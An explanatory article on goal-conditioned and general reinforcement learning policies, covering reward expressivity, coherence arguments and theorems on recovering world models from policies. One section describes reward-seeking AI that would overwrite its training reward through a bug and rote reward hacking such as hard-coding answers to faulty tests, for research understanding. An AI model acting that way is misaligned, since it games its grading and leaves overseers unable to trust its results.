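# Goal-directed and general policies in reinforcement learning: which methods carry over

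## Policies, rewards and goals

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much as it can of a numerical score, the reward. The system learns a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for each situation. Some policies take a goal as an extra input and act differently when the goal changes. Others have no such input and are trained on one fixed reward, which may be simple or a sum of a dozen terms. Many policies are not learned from a reward at all. Many results in learning theory, interpretability (the study of what happens inside trained networks) and AI safety concern policies that take goals, or agents assumed to be pursuing something. Which of those results hold for policies in general depends partly on mathematics and experiment and partly on definitions, because "goal-directed" and "reward-seeking" each have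 more than one meaning in this literature.

### States, rewards and returns

For a robot vacuum cleaner in a small flat, a *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment: which room the robot is in, how much charge it has, and which floors are dirty. An *action* is something it can do next, such as driving to another room or cleaning the one it is in. Actions can fail. If the wheels slip one time in ten on a rug between the hall and the kitchen, the *transition probability* from hall to kitchen, given the action "drive to the kitchen", is 0.9, and the probability of staying in the hall is 0.1. The probability of next state s′ after action a in state s is usually written P(s′|s,a). A *world model* is any approximation of these probabilities. The standard theory assumes that they depend only on the present state and action (the Markov property), so the state has to include anything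 about the past that still affects what happens next.

A *reward function* gives each step in the flat a number for how good it is, say 10 for cleaning the kitchen, 4 for cleaning the hall, and 0 for anything else. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines the environment without a reward, as a "controlled Markov process". Adding a reward function and a discount factor makes this a Markov decision process, the standard form of a reinforcement learning problem. Keeping the reward separate is useful because the same flat can be used for any number of tasks.

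A *policy*, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. More generally, a policy can depend on the whole history of states and actions, and one that uses only the current state is a special case. A policy can be a neural network, a printed table or the rule "always turn left". An *arbitrary policy* is any policy, with no assumption that it optimises anything.

The *return* is the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards usually shrunk by a discount factor γ below 1:

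G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Suppose the robot is in the hall, both floors are dirty, and it has charge for two more steps. If it cleans the hall at once, the return is 4. If it tries to drive to the kitchen and then cleans whichever room it is in, the result depends on the rug. With γ = 0.9, the expected return is 0.9 × (0.9 × 10) + 0.1 × (0.9 × 4) = 8.46. An *optimal policy* has the highest possible expected return, so here it drives. A policy's *regret* is the difference between that highest return and its own expected return, which is 4.46 for the policy that cleans the hall. Which policy is optimal depends on the reward and the discount. With γ = 0.3, the same drive has an expected return of only 2.82, so cleaning the hall becomes optimal.

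The expected return from a given starting point is called its *value*. The value of an action in a state, Q(s,a), is the expected return from taking that action first and following the policy afterwards. Many learning algorithms estimate Q and pick the action with the largest estimate.

### Adding a goal

If the robot now gets an app with a button for each room, its policy becomes π(a|s,g), where g is the button the owner last pressed. This is a *goal-conditioned policy*, an idea that *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) credits to Kaelbling (1993). If the owner presses "kitchen" and never presses another button, the policy reduces to π(a|s, kitchen), an ordinary policy that maps states to actions. A goal-conditioned policy therefore amounts to a set of ordinary policies, one per goal, usually implemented as a single network that shares what it learns across goals.

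The goal itself turns into a reward just as easily. *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (2023), which deals with robots that explore under human guidance, uses r_g(s) = 1(s = g): the reward is 1 in the goal state and 0 everywhere else. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can in principle work on that, although a reward that is nearly always zero gives it little to learn from. *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned RL Algorithms and Research* (2024) uses a slightly different reward, proportional to the chance that the very next state is the goal:

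r_g(s,a) = (1 − γ) γ P(next state = g | s, a)

Q is the discounted sum of these terms over time, which is the discounted probability of being at g in the future, with near moments weighted more than distant ones. For the goal "kitchen", Q measures how likely the robot is to be in the kitchen later if it takes action a now. Once g is fixed, the policy and reward are ordinary ones, and Q is an ordinary value function.

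The phrase "reach the kitchen" is ambiguous, though. *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* counts a goal as achieved if the robot is there when the episode (one complete run of the task) ends. The discounted sum is also higher if the robot arrives early and stays. A robot that passes through the kitchen and drives out again gets some reward under the discounted sum but fails the end-of-episode test. Each version is a particular reward function, and the two are similar but not identical.

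All of these rewards leave out a great deal. If the quickest way to the kitchen runs over wet paint, a reward that depends only on arriving there does not penalise taking it, while a general reward function can penalise damage to the paint, noise and wear on the brushes, and can trade them off against one another. A flat with n states also has only n single-state goals, but vastly more policies.

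Some authors use "goal" much more broadly. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) defines a goal as a pair of a compact code, given to the policy as input, and a function that measures progress. The code might be a target image, a pair of coordinates or a sentence such as "find a red object or a wooden one". On this definition, a multi-goal problem is a set of decision processes that differ only in their reward functions, which makes goals nearly as general as rewards. Richens and colleagues also go beyond single states, with goals that chain steps in order or offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine *or* finding an engineer and raising the alarm. A claim about "goal-conditioned policies" can therefore concern a robot with a list of destinations or something close to an instruction-follower, so it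 is worth checking which is meant.

Richens and colleagues define a version of regret for competence at goals. A policy has failure rate δ if, for every goal up to a given level of complexity, it succeeds with at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable probability. For example, if the best possible robot gets to the kitchen 90% of the time, a robot with a failure rate of 0.2 must get there at least 72% of the time. The definition doesn't depend on how the policy works internally.

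### Three meanings of "goal-directed"

Writers call a policy goal-directed because it takes a goal as an input, because it is optimal for some reward, or because its internal computation selects actions to bring about an outcome. A policy can have one of these properties without the others.

Whether a policy has a goal input depends only on what inputs the function takes, not on how well it reaches goals. For example, if a robot has buttons for choosing a goal but the wire behind them is loose, its policy still has a goal input, even though pressing the buttons doesn't change what the robot does.

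Optimality is a property of behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, discuss a graded definition of this kind from MacDermott and colleagues, under which a decision is goal-directed towards a utility function (a score for outcomes, much like a reward) to the extent that assuming the function is being optimised predicts the decision well. The usual example is a mouse in a grid. A mouse that keeps moving towards the cheese fits the assumption, and a mouse that wanders at random does not. Other researchers have tried to turn this definition into a measurement. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that if the cheese is removed, random wandering can no longer be told apart from the pursuit of cheese, because every path does equally well. By the same logic, every policy is optimal for a reward of zero everywhere. Calling a policy optimal for "some reward"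 therefore excludes nothing until the reward is specified, so a *reward-maximising policy* is a useful notion only if it means a policy that is optimal or nearly so for a *stated* reward function.

The idea of internal pursuit owes a good deal to psychology. Psychologists contrast goal-directed behaviour with habit. A stimulus sets off a habit more or less automatically, whereas goal-directed behaviour depends on knowledge of what an action leads to and of what that outcome is worth. In 1981 the psychologists Adams and Dickinson devised a way to tell them apart. They trained rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets, then withdrew the lever, let the rats eat pellets freely, and injected one group with a drug that causes nausea until those rats refused the pellets. When the lever came back, now disconnected, the injected rats pressed it less from the very start, although pressing had never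 been followed by sickness. They seemed to have put together two pieces of knowledge, that the lever brings pellets and that pellets are bad. Adams repeated the experiment a year later with rats that had made 500 rewarded presses instead of 100, and this time spoiling the pellets made little difference. Those rats had a habit. (Not every psychologist accepts the reading in terms of knowledge, but it is the common one.)

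Reinforcement learning has a roughly similar distinction between model-based methods, which plan with a world model, and model-free methods, which act from stored values or a stored policy. The forum post *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* connects this distinction to AI safety researchers' use of "goal-directed", with an example from the researcher Rohin Shah. One player of noughts and crosses searches ahead through the possible replies to find its best move, and another looks up every move in a giant table. Both make the same moves, so a test of optimality can't distinguish them, but most people would want to call only the searcher goal-directed. If the rules changed so that three in a row lost, the searcher would play differently as soon as it was given the new rules, while the player with the table would play as before.

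The match with psychology is loose. Shah's other examples of policies without goals include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A". The post concedes that these make odd habits, since a habit is at least adapted to some environment. In the discussion under the post, one commenter objected that strong model-free game players look goal-directed too. Another example from the discussion was a hard-coded maze solver that keeps its right hand on the wall. It seems to be trying to reach the exit, at least somewhat, even though it has no model. The commenter thought goal-directedness was a continuous spectrum, which seems right. A *goal-directed policy*, then, is one whose behaviour can be predicted well by assuming it pursues some outcome, or is produced by an internal process that pursues one. A policy can be goal-directed to a greater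 or lesser degree.

The meaning of "goal" can easily shift unnoticed. Colas and colleagues start with a psychologists' definition of a goal as a mental representation of a future object that an organism is committed to approach or avoid. A page later, they treat a goal as a code and a scoring function, which a lookup table with buttons could use.

### Two meanings of "reward-seeking"

The term "reward-seeking" is similarly ambiguous. Judged by its behaviour, a policy seeks reward if its actions maximise some reward function, even if nothing in the policy refers to reward. Reward helps determine how the policy's parameters change during training, but it need not be an input to the policy. Colas and colleagues note that the agent usually receives rewards for the steps it takes but has no access to the function that computes them. If the vacuum cleaner's reward comes from a dust sensor in its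 intake, for example, training might well produce a policy that drives the robot to dirty floors but contains nothing that corresponds to the sensor.

The other meaning is that the system aims at the grading itself. *Fitness-Seekers*, a post from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, describes an AI that aims for high reward on the current episode. If such an AI found a bug that let it overwrite the reward used in training, it would use the bug, even if the task was left undone and the logs showed a low score. Another Redwood Research post distinguishes the reward recorded in the log files from the reward the training algorithm uses, and an AI could raise the first without changing the second. An AI could also aim for the return that follows a single action rather than the reward for the whole episode, but both aims lead to the same behaviour when the only reward comes at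 the end, as is standard for language models.

*Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes reward-seeking from rote reward hacking, such as hard-coding the expected answer to a faulty test. A *reward-seeker* is a system that represents the process that grades it and acts on what it believes that process rewards. The two can be hard to tell apart from outside. A robot vacuum cleaner that tips out its dust and sucks it up again earns reward from its sensor indefinitely. Training may have reinforced this as a fixed routine, or the robot may be a reward-seeker that represents the sensor and acts on what it predicts the sensor will register. To find out which, someone would have to change the grading, let the robot learn of the change, and see whether it stops tipping out dust.

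### Carrying a method over

A method that researchers proved or tested on one class of policies may rely on a property that the wider class lacks. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* describes a self-imitation technique that treats an agent's past runs as successful demonstrations for the states they reached. If a robot sent to the study ends up in the kitchen, its run is a good example of how to get to the kitchen. This technique requires every state to be a possible goal. When the task is to balance clean floors against noise and battery wear, there is no obvious other task at which a bad run was a success. Richens and colleagues' procedure presents a policy with many either-or goals and uses its choices as data, so it requires a policy whose goal can be varied. In both cases, the original argument does not support the conclusion for policies that lack the required property,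 though a different technique might.

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether a method carries over. A theorem answers the question for every policy that meets its assumptions, and a counterexample can show that an assumption is necessary, but neither shows that real trained systems meet those assumptions. Experiments with learning algorithms can show whether a technique built for reaching states still works with other kinds of reward, at least on the tasks tested. Inference from behaviour can narrow down which goals are compatible with what a policy did, but more than one may remain. In Rajcic and Søgaard's example, a mouse may be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger. Researchers can also look inside a trained network for a representation of a goal, and if altering it changes the behaviour to match, this shows that the network uses it. Tests of language models can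 show what a particular system does when doing the task as intended and scoring well require different behaviour. Good behaviour in such a test is harder to interpret than bad, because, as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out, a system with the wrong objectives may behave well because good behaviour serves them.

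## What goals and rewards can express

A goal is easy to turn into a reward, so goal-reaching policies seem to be a special case of reward-maximising ones. How much smaller the goal-reaching class is depends on what the rewards can depend on. In a small enough environment, one can list every policy and count how many belong to each class.

### Sixteen policies in a corridor

A robot moves along a corridor of four cells, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right. In each cell it can go left (L) or right (R), and if it drives into the wall at either end it stays put. A deterministic policy picks one action for each cell, so there are 2⁴ = 16 such policies. RLLL, for example, goes right from cell 1 and left from the other three.

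Suppose the goal is a single cell and the robot has to take the shortest route there. For cell 1 the policy is LLLL, and for cell 4 it is RRRR. For cell 2, the robot must go right from cell 1 and left from cells 3 and 4. It can't stand still in cell 2, and whichever way it steps out it can be back one step later, so both RLLL and RRLL qualify. By the same reasoning, RRLL and RRRL qualify for cell 3. That makes five policies in all: LLLL, RLLL, RRLL, RRRL and RRRR. (If the episode ends when the robot arrives, the action in the goal cell no longer matters, but the list is the same.)

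Now suppose each cell can have any reward. Let V(1) to V(4) be the values of the cells, where a cell's value is the return the robot can expect from that cell if it acts as well as possible. The robot gets the same reward for its current cell whichever way it goes next, so the better action is the one that leads to the cell with the higher value.

| Cell | L leads to | R leads to | L is strictly better if |
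|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | V(1) > V(2) |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | V(1) > V(3) |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | V(2) > V(4) |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | V(3) > V(4) |

R is strictly better if the inequality points the other way. A policy can be uniquely optimal only if all four of its inequalities can hold together. For LRLR they can't, because they require V(1) > V(2) > V(4) > V(3) > V(1). RLRL reverses every inequality, which also produces a cycle. The other 14 policies produce no cycle, so for each one we can choose values that satisfy its inequalities and then compute the rewards using r(s) = V(s) − γV(next cell).

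RLLR is a good example of what the extra freedom allows. It requires V(2) to be the highest value and V(3) the lowest, so let the four values be 1, 2, 0 and 1, with γ = 0.5. The rewards are then 0, 1.5, −1 and 0.5. The negative reward in cell 3 could represent wet paint on the floor. A robot that starts in cell 4 stays there for a return of 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, because crossing the paint would give it only 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. A robot with cell 2 as its goal would drive through the paint.

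The count of five depends on a narrow idea of a goal. If "either end of the corridor" counts as a goal, then LLRR qualifies too. An agent with a policy for each goal also can't necessarily blend them into a policy for a combination of goals. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, give the example of a rat that knows the best route to a big cheese via a small blue one, and the best route via a small pink one. If the rat averages the two routes, it may walk straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones.

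Different rewards can also lead to the same policy. Abel and Ho cite a classic 1999 result by Ng and colleagues showing that a designer can add a bonus for progress without changing the optimal behaviour, if there is a matching penalty for slipping back. Without the penalty, the best plan may be to advance and retreat for ever.

The remaining two policies, LRLR and RLRL, can be made optimal once rewards may depend on actions. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 whenever it takes the action LRLR would take in its current cell, and 0 otherwise. LRLR then receives 1 at every step, for a return of 1/(1 − γ), and any deviation lowers the return. The same method can make any deterministic policy optimal in any environment.

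### Why "it maximises some reward" predicts nothing

Every deterministic policy maximises some reward, but this does not help predict what a policy will do. To write down the reward for LRLR, one must already know what the robot does in each cell.

Suppose someone has seen the robot go left in cell 1, right in cell 2 and left in cell 3, and wants to know what it will do in cell 4. If rewards may depend on actions, LRLL and LRLR are both still possible. If the robot's policy is uniquely optimal for a reward that depends only on cells, LRLR is impossible, so the robot must go left. Single-cell goals allow much stronger predictions. Among the five goal-reaching policies, a robot that goes right in cell 3 always goes right in cells 1 and 2 as well, so one observation settles two others. (Some measures of goal-directedness rule out rewards on actions for this reason.)

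Rohin Shah used the same construction to attack an argument about advanced AI. The argument starts from the fact that inconsistent preferences can lose someone money. For example, a person might prefer apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, and pay a penny for each swap to a fruit they prefer. After three swaps with a trader, they would have the fruit they started with and three pence less. Theorems about such cases, known as coherence arguments, conclude that an agent with consistent preferences acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. A very capable AI would presumably avoid being exploited in this way. Some people therefore conclude that advanced AI will tend to be goal-directed, as Grace (2021) describes in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*.

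Shah replies that the conclusion doesn't follow, because any policy maximises the utility function that gives 1 to whatever action the policy would take after each possible history and 0 to every other action. The constantly twitching robot, one of Shah's examples of a policy without goals, is therefore an expected utility maximiser, and no trader can exploit it. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the same point about whole histories. Whatever an agent did, it could have a utility function that rates that history above all others. Even going round in a circle can be consistent, as when a tourist pays three fares to fly from London to Rome, on to Athens and back to London because she wants the trip.

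Shah thinks people are likely to build goal-directed AI, but argues that the coherence theorems don't establish this without a further premise about what the AI cares about or how people will build it.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls Shah's argument technically sound but questions its importance. It says the argument misses that a system seems goal-directed when modelling it as maximising something is *useful*. That seems right, and it fits the corridor. "It is going to cell 4" is shorter than a list of four actions and would still apply in a corridor of a thousand cells, whereas the trivial reward for LRLR just repeats the list of actions.

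Another response is to restrict the utility function. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* uses a deterministic environment in which only the state at some final time has value, so actions cannot be rewarded for their own sake. In the corridor with one step left, LRLR would need ending in cell 1 to be worth more than ending in cell 2, and so on through the same cycle of inequalities, which no assignment of values can satisfy. Coherence now rules out some policies, unless all final states are equally good, in which case every policy is optimal.

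Grace defends the weaker claim in her title, that coherence arguments imply a force towards goal-directed behaviour. Training could plausibly supply such a force. If training scores a system on what it eventually achieves, running in circles wastes steps and lowers the score, so training will tend to remove that behaviour. But this argument relies on a fact about how people train AI systems, the sort of extra premise Shah asked for. Shah seems to be right on the narrow question of what the theorems prove.

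### Tasks that no reward expresses

The trivial reward singles out one policy. Many tasks allow several, and rewards cannot always express such tasks, even if they may depend on actions. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer who wants a reward function that will get a learner to do a task. The reward has to be *Markov*, meaning it can depend on the current state, the action and the next state but not on anything earlier. The task can be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of possible runs of some fixed length. A reward expresses a set of acceptable policies if each of them has a higher expected return from the starting state than every unacceptable policy. In a stricter version, the acceptable policies must also have equal expected returns.

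Abel and colleagues proved that, for each of these types of task, there are combinations of environment and task for which no Markov reward works. (Abel and Ho later restated the result for sets of policies as if there were such a task in every finite environment. That is too strong: with one state and two actions, some reward expresses every possible set.)

Their simplest example is "always move in the same direction" in a grid, where Bob may pick any direction. In the corridor, the acceptable policies would be LLLL and RRRR. If both are optimal from every cell, L and R must be equally good in every cell. Every mixture of them, including LRLR, is then optimal too, so the reward excludes no policies. Optimal actions in different states can be combined freely, so a Markov reward can't require them to match.

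The same thing goes wrong if Bob has two states and two actions and must use each action in exactly one state. Any reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal also makes it optimal to use the same action twice. Under the less strict version, Alice can forbid only the policy that uses the second action in both states by giving a slightly lower reward each time Bob uses that action. The three acceptable policies then have different returns, but all of them have higher returns than the forbidden one.

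In another example, the acceptable policy and an unacceptable one differ only in what they do in a state that Bob never reaches. Both have the same return from the start state, so no reward can rank one above the other. This example is less worrying, since Alice would be objecting to something that never happens.

To find out how common such failures are, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. They checked each set with a fast procedure, based on linear programming, that either finds a suitable reward or proves that none exists. In nearly every setting some of the sets were inexpressible, and the share grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. The exact shares don't matter much, because random sets of policies are not much like the tasks people care about. The task "always go the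 same way" is a more persuasive example because someone might really want it.

Another experiment used a grid with a goal, a fire, and a robot that slips 35% of the time. Only two policies were acceptable, both extremely cautious. They steer at right angles near the fire and rely on slips to make progress. The learner quickly found one of them when given a reward designed for that task, but with the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on a slightly different policy.

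### Conditions for the reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out the conditions a goal must meet for this to hold. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over lotteries between histories.

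Four of their conditions are the axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used for expected utility. *Completeness* means that for any two lotteries, either one is better or they are equally good. *Transitivity* rules out cycles of preference like the one in the fruit example. *Independence* means that if A is better than B, then a coin toss between A and C is better than the same coin toss between B and C. *Continuity* means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.

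If preferences satisfy these four axioms, there is a utility u(h) for every history h. One can then define the reward for each step as the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history so far. These rewards add up to the utility of the complete history minus that of the empty one, because the intermediate utilities cancel. So the hypothesis follows almost immediately if rewards may depend on the entire past, but computing such a reward may require perfect memory.

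For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Suppose A is better than B by some amount. If the same step t comes before each of them, then "t, then A" must be better than "t, then B" by γ(t) times that amount, where γ(t) is between 0 and 1. Preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there is a Markov reward r and a discount γ, which may vary from step to step, such that

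u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

An earlier step can therefore weaken or cancel a preference about what comes next, but can't reverse it. The task of using each of two actions exactly once breaks this rule, because after either action, the other is better.

Some ordinary-looking goals violate the older axioms. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner should clean as many rooms as possible while keeping its *expected* noise within a limit. Plan A cleans one room and is exactly at the limit. Plan B cleans three rooms but is one unit over, so A is better. Plan C cleans nothing and is one unit under. If a coin toss decides between A and C, the robot cleans half a room on average and its expected noise is within the limit. If the toss decides between B and C, the robot cleans one and a half rooms on average and its expected noise is exactly at the limit, so this option is better. This reversal violates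 the independence axiom. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example, and another in which a constrained goal violates continuity.

Risk aversion causes a different problem. In another of their examples, an agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses to receive another 0 or 1. If it always chooses 1, its total has a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If it chooses the opposite of what it first received, its total is always 1, which is better if the goal is to maximize the mean minus more than 2 times the variance. To do this, the agent has to remember what it first received. An ordinary Markov reward always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, so it can't express this goal unless the state includes the earlier reward.

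There are also philosophical reasons to doubt completeness. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a reward cannot encode goals that involve incomparable or incommensurable values. For example, a single number cannot capture the goal of someone who thinks there is no fact about how much mercy makes up for a loss of justice.

Markov rewards can still express some tasks with several objectives or some aversion to risk. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives the exact conditions under which they can, and does the same for "modal" tasks, which concern what the agent *could* do as well as what it does. Abel and Ho list ten other ways to state a goal, including average reward, explicit constraints and temporal logic (a formal language for requirements such as "first this, then that"), and rate eight of them as more expressive than Markov reward. Markov rewards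 remain popular partly because they are easy to compute with.

### Objectives that are not sums of rewards

Some objectives concern the overall pattern of behaviour. Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, describe these with the *occupancy measure*, written M(s,a), which is the share of its time that a policy spends taking action a in state s, with later moments counting for less. An ordinary return is, up to a constant, a weighted sum of these shares:

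Σ M(s,a) R(s,a)

The rewards R are the weights, so a reward for reaching a single state puts all the weight on that state. A *general utility* is any smooth function f(M), not necessarily a weighted sum. It can express goals such as exploring as evenly as possible or spending time in the same proportions as a human demonstrator.

Their counterexample has one state and two actions. Let p be the fraction of the time that the agent takes the first action, and suppose the objective is to use both actions as evenly as possible, as measured by entropy. Entropy is 0 if p is 0 or 1 and peaks at p = ½. With rewards r₁ and r₂ for the two actions, the objective would instead be pr₁ + (1 − p)r₂. This is a straight line in p, so it is highest at one end unless the rewards are equal, in which case it is flat and every p is optimal. So no choice of rewards makes p = ½ the only optimum.

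This also limits the claim that every policy maximises some reward. For any sum of Markov rewards, there is an optimal policy that never randomises. A policy that tosses a coin in cell 2 of the corridor can at best tie with policies that don't, so it is never uniquely optimal, even if rewards depend on actions. The reason is closely related to independence. If two histories are equally good, independence makes a coin toss between them exactly as good as either one, whereas an agent that values variety would rather toss the coin. (Bagatella and colleagues also built an algorithm for such objectives.)

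### Turning a reward into a goal

A problem about rewards can also be rewritten as a problem about reaching a state. *Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2012) describes a well-known reduction to the *stochastic shortest path problem*, in which an agent whose moves have random results has to reach a terminal state at the lowest expected total cost. The reduction works for any problem with discount γ. It adds a terminal state that the agent enters with probability 1 − γ at every step, whatever it does, and multiplies all the other transition probabilities by γ so that the probabilities still sum to 1.

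With γ = 0.9, the robot now has a 10% chance of stopping for good after each step. It collects its first reward for certain, its second with probability 0.9, its third with probability 0.81, and so on. The expected total, with no discounting, equals the old discounted return. However, the terminal state isn't much of a goal, because every policy gets there eventually. Good policies still differ from bad ones in the reward they collect on the way.

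One more change produces a real goal. Rescale the rewards to lie between 0 and 1, and replace the terminal state with two, called "success" and "failure". When the robot stops, send it to success with a probability equal to the reward for its last action, and to failure otherwise. The robot stops after its first step with probability 1 − γ, after its second with probability γ(1 − γ), and so on, so

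P(success) = (1 − γ)r₁ + γ(1 − γ)r₂ + γ²(1 − γ)r₃ + … = (1 − γ)G

If the rewards are uncertain, their expected values replace them. A policy that maximises the chance of reaching success therefore also maximises the expected return. When the corridor is modified in this way, using the trivial reward for LRLR and γ = 0.9, a robot that follows LRLR is certain to reach success, while one that goes the wrong way on its first step and follows LRLR afterwards succeeds 90% of the time. LRLR is the best way to reach a single state in the modified corridor, although in the original it wasn't the shortest route to anywhere, or even uniquely optimal for any reward on cells. The same is true of all 16 policies if the corridor is modified separately for each.

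Goal problems can become reward problems too. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies language models that earn reward for a correct final answer. It shows that if γ is close enough to 1, the policies with the highest discounted return are shortest-path policies, which take the fewest steps among the policies that maximise the chance of success. *Bayesian learning for the stochastic shortest path problem* (2026) treats the undiscounted problem with a goal state as more general than the discounted problem.

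Whether goal-reaching is a special case of reward-maximising therefore depends on whether one may change the environment. If the corridor has to stay as it is, goals are the narrower class, with 5 policies against 14 or 16 for rewards. If one may add states and random endings, any discounted reward can be rewritten as a goal. This moves the information in the reward function into the transition probabilities, for example by sometimes sending the robot to a "failure" state when it turns the wrong way. A real corridor has no such transitions, and the rewriting doesn't help a method that needs goals to be places the robot can visit.

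The rewriting also leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, so it can't make "always move in the same direction" expressible as a Markov reward. Adding memory to the state can. If the state records the robot's last move, a Markov reward function can reward repeating that move. Bowling and colleagues note that extra state also resolves the case where each action has to be used once and the case of the risk-averse agent. Adding memory also removes the difference between rewards on states and rewards on actions. If the state records the previous cell and the last move, a reward function on states alone can reward LRLR.

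Changing the environment without adding states helps less. Abel and colleagues proved that for some tasks no reward works, even if Alice can also choose the transition probabilities. The same is true if she can choose the discount instead. They also found tasks that can be expressed in each of several environments, but not with the same reward in all of them. So if Alice doesn't know which of those environments Bob will be in, she may have no reward that is sure to work.

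## Theorems on recovering a world model from a policy

A policy that does well in an environment seems to need some knowledge of it. Planning takes a world model and a goal and produces a policy, while inverse reinforcement learning takes a world model and a policy and infers the goal. Richens and colleagues study the remaining combination, asking how much of the world model someone can recover from a policy and its goals. Researchers have now answered this both for policies that take goals as input and for policies that are optimal for one fixed reward, so we can compare how much of the world model someone can still recover without the goal input.

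An early version of this idea is Conant and Ashby's 1970 *good regulator theorem*, which is usually summarized as the claim that anything able to control a system must be a model of that system. According to Richens and colleagues, the theorem shows only that, under several strong assumptions, a controller that makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy, which Conant and Ashby then interpret as a model. But a deterministic policy can be constant, and it would be odd to say that a robot that turns left whatever happens has a model of anything.

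### Either-or goals

The newer theorem is about agents that take goals as input. The goals are sequences of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen, then cleaning it, then returning to the charger. Each sub-goal names some states or actions and requires the agent to reach one of those states or take one of those actions now, at the next step or eventually. The number of sub-goals is the goal's *depth*, and a goal that offers alternative sequences has the depth of the longest one. The theorem requires the agent's failure rate relative to the best possible agent to be at most δ for all goals up to some depth n.

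Richens and colleagues also assume that the environment is finite, that its transition probabilities don't change, that the agent can see the full state, and that every state is reachable from every other. The policy has to be deterministic. They assume nothing about how the agent was built or trained.

To see how the proof works, take the vacuum cleaner and the rug between the hall and the kitchen. An attempt to drive across succeeds with probability 0.9, but suppose we don't know this. We can give the robot any goal and look at what its policy does first. We give it a goal with two alternatives:

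- start by driving, then make ten attempts at the crossing, of which at most k succeed
- start by cleaning, then make ten attempts at the crossing, of which more than k succeed

The robot's first action only signals which alternative it has picked and doesn't count as an attempt. After that, the robot has little influence on the result. Each attempt consists of driving from the hall towards the kitchen, and it succeeds with probability 0.9, which the robot can't change. Between attempts the robot has to return to the hall, which it can always do eventually, and there is no time limit. So the number of successes in ten attempts has the same binomial distribution as the number of heads in ten tosses of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time.

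| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k successes | Better opening action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7% | 93% | clean |
| 8 | 26% | 74% | clean |
| 9 | 65% | 35% | drive |
| 10 | 100% | 0% | drive |

An optimal robot cleans first for every k up to 8 and drives first from k = 9 onwards. It switches at the median number of successes. The median is always close to the mean, which is ten times the probability we want, so we can estimate that probability as 9/10 = 0.9 without watching the robot cross the rug. Doing the same for every combination of state, action and next state gives a complete world model.

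A less reliable robot may switch in the wrong place, but only slightly. With δ = 0.5, it may pick the 35% alternative at k = 9, because 35% is more than half of 65%, but it can't pick the 26% alternative at k = 8, because 26% is less than half of 74%. So it switches at 9 or 10, and our estimate is 0.9 or 1.

### How accurate the model is

For a transition with true probability P, Richens and colleagues prove that the error of the estimate is at most

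√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Each attempt takes two sub-goals and the opening action takes one more, so a goal of depth n = 101 allows 50 attempts. For P = 0.5, the bound is about 0.07 if δ = 0 and 0.10 if δ = 0.5. These bounds hold for any agent of this kind, but they are quite loose in this example. An optimal agent would switch at exactly 25 successes out of 50. An agent with δ = 0.5 would switch between 23 and 27, giving an error of at most 0.04.

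Greater depth can make up for poor reliability. If δ = 0.99, so that the agent only has to reach a hundredth of the best achievable success rate, the bound for P = 0.5 is again 0.10 at a depth of 5,001. This seems too good to be true, and it depends heavily on the assumption that the policy is deterministic.

The bound is also weak for rare events. If the wheels slip only once in a thousand crossings, an optimal robot with 50 attempts will always bet on no slips at all, and we would conclude that slipping is impossible. An agent with a limited horizon doesn't need to know about such transitions. (If P is exactly 0 or 1, the error is zero, because a competent agent never picks an alternative that can't happen.)

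The agent only needs to be competent at the goals the procedure uses, not at every goal of depth n. Richens and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why agents trained on a limited set of tasks can sometimes do others. If the training tasks are varied enough to require a world model, that model contains what the agent needs for any other well-defined task.

### Goals for the next step only

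At n = 1 the bound has a zero in the denominator, so it guarantees nothing. This could mean that short-sighted agents don't need a world model, or just that a better proof is needed to recover one from their policies. Richens and colleagues settled the question with a second theorem about *myopic* agents, which are optimal for every goal of the form "be in one of these states at the next step". They prove that such an agent's policy puts no limits on any transition probability.

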